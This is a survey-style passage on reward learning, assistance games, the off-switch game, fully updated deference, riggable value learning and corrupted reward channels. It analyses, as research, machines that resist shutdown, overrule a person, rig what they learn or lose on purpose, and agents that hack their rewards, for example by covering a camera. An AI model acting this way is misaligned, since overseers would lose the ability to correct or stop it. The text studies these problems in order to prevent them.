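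Researchers compared writing a separate reward function for each environment with writing a single function for all of them. Thirty people worked on grid maps, and another 60 adjusted the movements of a robot arm near a person and a vase. Writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Inverse reward design improved the single function too, but separate functions still did better.

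Follow-up studies on other sets of grid maps found smaller gains, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage largely disappeared when each map contained all five types of terrain, since the designer then had to balance all of them at once anyway. It also disappeared when each map had only two types, because the trade-off was easy. Participants had to reproduce a path the experimenters showed them, so the studies did not test whether people can decide what they want in each environment.

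Multiplying likelihoods can also mislead the agent if the model of the designer is wrong. Suppose one source of evidence supports a penalty of about 1 for breaking a vase, and another supports a penalty of about 9. If both likelihoods are bell curves of equal width, their product is a narrower curve centred on 5, so the agent becomes confident in a value that neither source supports. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that such a conflict should make an agent less certain. Their algorithm spreads probability over a wider range of reward functions, which somewhat reduces how much the agent can learn from either source.

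### Searching for environments where the proxy fails

The designer also has to decide which environments to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot help with this. The robot uses the designer's latest proxy reward to update its beliefs about the true reward, then proposes the environment where it expects the designer's next proxy to reduce its uncertainty the most. The designer revises the proxy and the process repeats. Kleine Buening and colleagues also choose environments to learn about rewards, but they ask for demonstrations instead of proxy rewards.

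He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than picking random environments or the most crowded ones. One useful test was a road with only two other cars, where the current proxy caused a crash.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments led to fewer violations of seven driving rules, including bans on collisions and leaving the road, than the alternatives did. In some of the most revealing proposed environments, the car broke none of these rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed it.

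This approach reduces surprises after deployment, but only in environments the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no lava, the robot cannot propose a map that contains it.

### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

A designer can also choose a bad proxy because they are mistaken about what the agent can do or what its actions will cause. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer mistakes the unsafe switch for the safe one and rewards the robot for pressing it.

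Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function gives the right result in both the world the designer imagines and the real one. They conclude that looking for a single true reward function can be a mistake. But their example depends on attaching rewards to actions. Because the robot can do nothing after pressing a switch, the designer can reward only the pressing. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both worlds. The example is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding a particular method than against the idea of a true reward.

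An instruction can reveal what a person wants even when it rests on a false belief about the agent. In *Goal Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, someone asks a robot for tea and tells it to climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out where the plan would have led if it could. It finds that the person may care about the quality of the leaves, the position of the ladder, or both, and can then ask them.

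The method in *Expectation Alignment* does something similar with a reward function:

1. It finds the best policies for the proxy in the world as the designer imagines it.
2. It lists the states that all of these policies visit, which the designer may want the robot to reach, and the states that none of them visit, which the designer may want it to avoid.
3. It looks for a policy in the real world that reaches everything on the first list and avoids everything on the second.
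4. If there is no such policy, it asks the designer about the states that cause the conflict, updates the lists and tries again.

In five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, Expectation Alignment needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average. But this version skipped the inference over reward functions and instead rewarded the states on one list and penalised those on the other, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. Expectation Alignment also needs an accurate model of what the designer believes, which the experiments supplied.

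### When the proxy was already wrong in training

Inverse reward design and most of these extensions assume that the proxy leads to sensible behaviour in the environment where the designer tested it. When this is false, the inference can make matters worse. In the traffic example of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, a reward for average speed makes a car stop on the ramp during training. An agent using inverse reward design would treat stopping there as evidence of what the designer wants. Lowering β weakens this mistaken inference, but also weakens correct ones. In the earlier example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the evidence that grass matters from 8:1 to about 1.4:1.

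Designers keep changing the reward function until they are satisfied, which gives some support to the assumption, but early drafts are less reliable. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examines reward functions that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with robot hands. Of Eureka's functions, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4% let the robot score highly while failing the task. The figures for URDP were 12.6% and 4.7%. Eureka tries several candidates and keeps the best, so its rates probably overstate the faults in its final choices.

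Even established reward functions can fail this test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the reward functions that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training alone explained this, the researchers also wrote simple policies by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and another made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward.

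Watching the robot may not reveal the problem either. The researchers' ratings of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark scores well for simple manipulation (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer who checked only the video could have approved it. The study was small, but it suggests the assumption is safest where the designer can see everything that matters.

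### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from proxies that already fail in training. Their method keeps the proxy and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations. The method then fits g to all the comparisons so far by minimising the sum of three terms:

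- a standard penalty for failing to predict the person's choices;
- a penalty for changing the reward of either course of action when the proxy already ranked the pair correctly;
- a penalty for changing the reward of the better course of action when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly.

Suppose a robot has to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The proxy gives 90 for standing there and 20 for the reference policy, which waters a few tomatoes. To match the person's preference, g could raise the 20 or lower the 90. The third term favours lowering the 90, so that the robot does not learn to copy the reference policy's mistakes. This suits an optimistic proxy, one that never gives any step less than its true reward. The last two penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so the data can eventually override the bias towards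 lowering the 90.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tomato task and on simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment. After two rounds it beat every alternative on three of the four tasks, and on traffic it matched a method that learned a reward function from scratch. On the tomato task, the two rounds took 722 comparisons. After about 1,800 comparisons, the method that started from scratch had learned to reward the robot for being at a tomato, so the robot stayed at one and left the others dry.

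The method can work even when the proxy is not optimistic. It did best on the insulin task, although the proxy there penalised good treatment for its cost. It also worked with deliberately pessimistic proxies on the other three tasks, although the tomato task then needed more comparisons. It failed when it started from a random reward function, so the proxy does need to contain some information about the task.

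The savings are relative to methods that need even more data. Two rounds of the pandemic task used 12,482 comparisons, all from a simulated person whose choices followed the true reward with some noise. Performance on the tomato task fell when the noise doubled. With that much noise, a comparison the person had gotten right 90% of the time would be right only 75% of the time. Real people may also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring a robot that scratches an itch too hard because the video doesn't show the force.

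## Agents that learn the objective while acting on it

In inverse reward design and most other kinds of reward learning, the agent first works out a reward function and then optimises it. An agent can instead keep learning about its objective while pursuing it. Such an agent has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because what it learns can still change what it does. But its actions affect the evidence it learns from, so it may also gain by steering that evidence.

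### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called an agent of this kind a value learner. It starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which gives a single number for a whole history of actions and observations. It takes the action a for which this sum is largest:

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

P(h | a) is the probability that history h results if the agent takes action a next. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h.

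Suppose a machine makes drinks for someone who wants tea with probability 60% and coffee with probability 40%. The right drink gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one 0, and asking reduces the reward by 1 because it interrupts the person. Making tea without asking has an expected reward of 6. If the machine asks, it will hear the answer and make the right drink, so the reward is 10 − 1 = 9.

The machine gets this result only because the history h in P(U | h) includes the person's answer. If it judged every drink by the probabilities it holds now, tea would be worth 6 and coffee 4 whatever the person said. Asking would then seem worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 4.2, and the machine would never ask. The online post *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a sandwich-delivery drone, which behaves sensibly only if it judges each action by the utility function it will have afterwards.

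Dewey's formula does not specify P(U | h), so somebody still has to decide which utility functions to include and what counts as evidence for each. The entry on value learning at LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, adds that human values can change and that a powerful agent could affect them.

### Assistance games

An assistance game fills part of this gap by treating a person's behaviour as evidence about the goal. The person and the machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ describes the goal. Only the person knows θ. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of R, so the machine does best by learning what it needs to know about θ and acting on it.

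The machine that makes drinks has two more options in this game. It can wait until the person takes out a teacup or a coffee mug, with a penalty of 0.5 for the delay. It can also leave the person to make the drink, with a penalty of 3 for the effort.

| What the machine does | Value if it is 60% sure of tea | Value if it is 97% sure of tea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes tea at once | 6 | 9.7 |
| Asks | 9 | 9 |
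| Waits for the cup or mug | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Leaves it to the person | 7 | 7 |

At 60% confidence, the machine waits. If the person's movements gave no clue, it would ask, and if it could not understand the answer, it would leave the drink to the person. At 97%, it makes tea straight away. Nobody has to program these behaviors separately, because they all follow from the shared reward and the machine's uncertainty.

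The person also has a reason to help the machine learn, for example by taking out the teacup earlier than necessary. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the person acts as if nobody were watching.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have and everything it might learn. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

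Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant knew so little about the house that most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

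The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the score, but an assistant isn't told which blocks are correct or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both, and also to suggest actions and estimate future reward. The search uses these predictions to simulate the results of each action.

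Training takes far more games than real people could play, so the assistant practises with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several ways of simulating them. Simulations that assumed near-optimal play matched real people poorly. One finished 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%. The best approach combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

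The next table compares assistants that worked with this simulated person on new houses. The pretrained assistant predicts what the person would do next and takes that action when it is confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The fine-tuned assistant also learned to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
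| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house five times, once for practice, once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order after the practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as by removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

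This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal while helping with it. But the participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had the plan in front of them, and the rule for scoring blocks was fixed in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with a second language model judging whether the user's task was done. That judge would be a proxy for the user, so the usual risk of reward hacking would apply.

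### Two results on solving the game efficiently

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no guarantee of finding a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presents the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game played over many rounds. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts. The machine sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

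Joint policies are difficult to search because there are so many. With 10 possible goals and five actions each for the person and the machine, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching them all by using diminishing returns, meaning that each extra link between a human action and a machine response adds less than it would have to a shorter list of links.

Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The total shortfall from that 63% grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as √T if the person and machine agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds averages 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every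 problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm, which changes its policy only rarely so that the machine can keep up. It also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins, so it doesn't cover a machine whose actions change what the person wants.

The other July 2026 result concerns games where the person can reveal the goal in a single move. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. The squat shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1, and each incorrect block loses 1.

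Suppose the person wants the squat shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person chooses as if working alone. Someone who wanted the squat shape would always build at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would build at the side or on top equally often. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the squat shape only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person builds on top, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and builds at the side. The person gets the wrong shape either way, and this happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the squat shape is below 1/3.

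Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes the person is trying to communicate. It imagines a person who expects to work with the ordinary robot and knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. With one setting for how often it makes them, the person's options have these expected rewards:

| What the person wants | Build at the side | Build on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
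| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to build on top, because that makes the ordinary robot less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side therefore signals the squat shape, and the new robot responds by building at the side too. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning solves the game if each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

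The proof assumes a perfectly rational person. Someone who wanted the tall shape but carelessly built at the side would get the squat one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This is convincing for people who can learn the robot's convention, but less so for someone who has only one chance.

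### Why an uncertain machine might keep its off switch

A machine with a fixed objective often has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason. In the game, a robot can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

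*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

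Let U be the value of the action to the person. If the person always decides correctly, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

The first is the gain over doing nothing, which is 18 in the hotel example. The second is the gain over acting without asking, which is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Both gains are above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it thinks one is much more likely.

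The argument depends on the person's choice being informative. If a random event such as lightning switched the assistant off 40% of the time, waiting for it would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the assistant would do better to prevent it and book the hotel.

People's choices are informative but not perfectly reliable, and a confident machine tolerates very little error in them. Neth considers a second assistant that thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. The comparison below of the two assistants assumes that Alice gives the wrong answer with some small probability, whatever she really wants.

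| Possible value of the hotel | Book without asking | Ask, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The second assistant would still value Alice's answer, but it would not always defer to it. If Alice errs 5% of the time, booking the hotel after she says no is still worth about 11 on average, so an assistant that could overrule her would do so.

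Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the point by making deference depend on how confident the machine is in its own decision and in the person's. The person may know more about what they want, while the machine may process data faster, as in stock trades that take milliseconds. The danger is that the machine could misjudge which of them is more reliable.

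Neth also questions whether every machine would value information. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as judged before the agent receives it, if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating often requires too much computation, so a realistic machine can't be certain that it will update this way. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also avoid information because the information could mislead it.

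This can keep a pessimistic agent from ever asking. Suppose the first assistant considers only the worst case and thinks Alice might approve the hotel by mistake. Booking and asking both have a worst case of −40, so the assistant does nothing. Some pessimistic designs deal with this separately by having the agent hand control to a trusted mentor when rewards may be low.

### When there is nothing left to learn

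The gain from deferring shrinks to zero as the machine becomes certain of what people want. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, argues that this makes uncertainty a poor safeguard. In its example, a machine starts with three candidate utility functions and pursues the first. Its programmers then try to shut it down, and the machine concludes that one of the other two must be right. It doesn't know which, but it believes the programmers do.

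Suppose a compromise between the two remaining candidates would be worth 4 under either. If the programmers shut the machine down and pursue the right one themselves, the result is worth 7, so the machine prefers shutdown to a compromise. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursue that one more effectively than people could, for a result worth 10. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

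The machine might accept shutdown if it could not learn which candidate was right. If it expected to become only 65% sure, and the wrong choice was worth 0, carrying on would be worth 6.5, less than the 7 from shutdown. Arbital argues that this is hard to arrange. The machine defers only because it believes that people's actions depend on which candidate is right, so it can learn which one is right by watching them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the machine averages over it and behaves as if it had a single fixed utility function.

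According to Arbital, a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting, but this requires the right candidate objectives and the right rule for learning from evidence. Anyone who had both would already have solved most of the problem. People want an off switch partly in case they got one of these wrong, which is when the machine fails to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour and may ask about it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

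A participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find this problem very compelling. The problem matters less for a machine that has narrow tasks and keeps meeting new goals, such as the Minecraft assistant, which has something to learn from every new house. It matters most for a machine that can act on a large scale and whose candidate objectives all leave out something important. Uncertainty seems to help a machine learn from people, but it can't replace an off switch that works even when the machine is sure it is right.

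### Choosing what to learn

An agent that learns values while acting on them may also prefer to learn some values over others. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) warns that an agent's current values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have.

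A process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment that the agent can't change. Formally, the environment μ fixes a probability for each reward function R, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent is learning about facts its actions can't change, so no policy can change the average result. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

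The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. In the experiments, the child is an agent on a small grid, and the father is nearer than the mother. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 under the banker reward, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward. Each step subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it weights the two reward functions equally. The experiments treat the mother's answer as correct.

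| What the agent knows about the parents' answers | What the agent does | Reward it expects | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother will choose banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both will choose doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each is equally likely to choose either, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
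| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The process is riggable in the first two cases. In the first, the agent already knows what the mother will answer, but it has to hear her before the banker reward counts fully, so it wastes 0.4 on a detour to ask her. In the second, it knows that asking would leave it with the doctor reward, so it avoids asking and keeps half of the banker reward.

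The third case is unriggable, because either parent gives a 50% chance of each career. The agent can still influence what it learns, so it asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career. Only the fourth case is uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared answer is already settled and doesn't depend on whom the agent asks.

A riggable process can also make an agent choose something that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will choose banker, the father will choose doctor, and asking the mother carries an extra penalty of 1. Ignoring the penalty for steps, the agent expects a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and 1 from asking him. It therefore asks the mother, although asking the father would give it 1 more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process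 never makes this kind of sacrifice.

Unriggable processes have their own problems. For example, a chess program might be assigned white or black by a coin flip and rewarded when its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns its reward when its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

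### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable: the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. They compare this to an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains in an hour can write its own, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

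In the experiments, the default policy was to go to the mother, so the correct reward was always the one she would choose. In the first case, the counterfactual agent took the money directly and earned 9.9. In the second, it went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In the third, it walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0, about twice the true reward of the ordinary agent. In the fourth, both agents earned 5.2.

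To use this method, the agent needs to estimate what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. Its designers also have to choose a default policy that leads to good answers, and define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy them in unintended ways. If the default policy leads to a mistaken answer, the agent will act on that answer.

The remedy also limits how much people can correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle much of it in advance. But one reason to build an agent that keeps learning is that people discover mistakes as they go. An uninfluenceable agent can still treat a person's objection as evidence about what that person wants. If the rule for interpreting objections is wrong, though, people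 can't rely on the agent to let them replace it.

### When the reward signal itself is wrong

Even an agent that doesn't try to steer its learning can receive false evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there. The two are equal in most states but differ in corrupt ones, perhaps because a sensor is broken or the agent has tampered with it.

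Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that detects dirt. If a cloth covers the camera, the robot observes a reward of 10 in a dirty room, where the true reward is 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn a state's reward only by visiting that state. Each time it visits the state where the camera is covered, it observes 10 again, so more visits can't reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no agent can reliably do well in this situation, because the same observations fit both a clean room and a dirty room with a covered camera.

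The robot can break this deadlock by comparing reports on the room from independent sources, such as a second camera or a person in the hall. If it has three sources and at most one is corrupt while the others are accurate, the majority report is correct. In general, 2q + 1 sources are enough if at most q of them are corrupt and the rest are accurate. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, because the agent can learn about one state while it is in another.

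Assistance games and learning from people's comparisons can provide this kind of feedback, since people can judge situations that the agent isn't currently in. But the sources of feedback must not share a fault. Three cameras running the same faulty software are no better than one. The user trial of GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that had helped cause the problem.

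When extra sources are unavailable, the agent can reduce the danger by optimising less. Suppose 20 uncorrupted states have observed rewards between 8 and 9, and one corrupt state has an observed reward of 10. An agent that always picks the highest observed reward will choose the corrupt state. An agent that picks at random among all 21 will choose it less than 5% of the time, but will sometimes get an 8 when it could have had a 9. This works only while corrupt states are rare among those that look good. A robot that can cover cameras in many ways may create enough corrupt states to make a random choice unsafe too.

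## Environments in which ethical behaviour earns the most reward

Many agents have a goal of their own, such as reaching a destination quickly, unlike value learners and the machines in assistance games, which have no goal apart from what people want. Whoever runs such an agent's environment may not control how it learns, but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to set extra rewards so that any agent that maximises its total reward also behaves ethically.

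They call the result an ethical environment because they count rewards as part of the environment. Their method changes only the reward function, unlike putting a gate in front of the rug.

Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, contrasts the environment-designer approach with an agent-centric approach, which relies on the agent to apply its learning algorithm correctly. The former borrows from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants.

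### Three rewards and one weight

At each step the agent receives three rewards:

- an individual reward R₀ for its own goal;
- a normative reward R_N, which is negative when the agent breaks a norm and otherwise zero;
- an evaluative reward R_E, which is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and otherwise zero.

Problems with several reward functions are called multi-objective, and a policy has a separate value for each function, here V₀, V_N and V_E. A policy is ethical if it has the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest V₀ of all the ethical policies. Because an ethical policy must maximise both V_N and V_E, an agent can't make up for breaking norms by collecting praise.

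Ordinary learning algorithms need a single number, so the designer combines the three rewards into

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where w is the ethical weight. Ethical embedding means finding a w for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever the problem is finite and has at least one ethical policy.

To see why, let π be an ethical-optimal policy, ρ an unethical one, and V_e the sum of V_N and V_E. Since π is best on both ethical counts and ρ is not, V_e(π) is higher than V_e(ρ). So π has the higher total once

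w > (V₀(ρ) − V₀(π)) / (V_e(π) − V_e(ρ))

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the largest, and any weight above it works.

The paper compares its condition to the principle that "ought implies can", but the condition is more demanding than this comparison suggests, because a single policy has to be best both at keeping norms and at doing good. If a robot could rescue someone only by breaking a promise, no policy would be ethical in this sense and the theorem would not apply.

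The theorem doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result on strict priorities, because ethical embedding only has to make the right policies optimal, not rank every policy correctly.

### The Public Civility Game

In this game, two agents move across a small grid towards their own goals, and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's way. The right agent's behaviour is fixed. The left agent gets an individual reward of 20 at its goal and −1 anywhere else. It gets a normative reward of −10 if it throws the garbage at the other agent, and an evaluative reward of 10 if it pushes the garbage into a bin.

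In the first of its three steps, the algorithm finds every policy that is best for some positive w. This set, known as the partial convex hull, contains three policies here.

| Policy | V₀ | V_N | V_E | Total | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncivil: throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 4.67 − 10w | w < 0.24 |
| Norm-abiding: doesn't throw it, but doesn't bin it | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 < w < 0.7 |
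| Civil: pushes it into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | w > 0.7 |

These values fit a discount factor of 0.7. The uncivil agent gets −1 three times and then 20, for a total of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. The norm-abiding agent takes one more step than the uncivil agent, and the civil agent takes two more than the uncivil agent. The civil agent bins the garbage on its fifth step, so the reward of 10 is discounted to 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4.

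The second step picks out the ethical-optimal policy. Only the civil policy has both the highest V_N and the highest V_E.

The third step finds the weight w above which the civil policy earns the most reward. The uncivil and norm-abiding policies tie when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, so w = 0.24. The norm-abiding and civil policies tie when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, so w = 0.7. The civil policy earns more than the uncivil one from about 0.33, but the norm-abiding policy earns more than both until 0.7. A designer who guessed a weight of 0.5 would get an agent that does no harm but leaves the garbage lying around.

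Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The agent learned to bin the garbage on the way to its goal. Rodríguez Soto's thesis applies the same method to a chatbot that runs surveys inside a game. The chatbot learned to question players respectfully while still trying to get as much information as possible.

### Several agents

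When there are several agents, the reward each one earns depends on what the others do. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) therefore look for a weight on the ethical reward that makes ethical behaviour each agent's best choice whatever the others do. They prove that such a weight exists if every agent has a policy that, whatever the others do, is ethically best and, among the ethical policies, best for the agent itself.

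The weight is the largest that any agent would need to behave ethically if all the others already did. This method is meant for situations where a few agents can achieve the ethical goal for everyone, as when one passer-by can pull a child out of a pond. An agent is most tempted to leave the job to others when they are already doing it, so a weight that is large enough in that case should also be large enough in the others.

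One test is a game in which agents need a certain number of apples to survive, and some are better at gathering them than others. Agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. In a small version with two agents, they learned to use the box so that both survived.

In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) scaled the game up to three and five agents, each controlled by a neural network that saw only the squares around the agent. An agent with enough apples to survive got an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one and −1 for taking one from the box. The researchers trained the agents with an ethical weight of 10, then with a weight of 0, and calculated the weight at which the two resulting behaviours would earn the same total return. For one of the good gatherers in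 the larger game, behaving ethically lowered the individual return from −125.33 to −164.65 and raised the ethical return from −0.28 to 15.33, so the two behaviours tie at a weight of 39.32/15.61, or about 2.5.

They chose weights of 2.8 for three agents and 2.6 for five. In 1,000 simulated games of each size, every agent survived and none did anything that the ethical reward penalises. With a weight of 0, at least one agent died in every game. In the three-agent game, the chosen weight lowered the good gatherer's individual return from −44 to −101 and raised the returns of the two weaker gatherers from −395 to −261 and from −500 to −215.

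### Ranking several values

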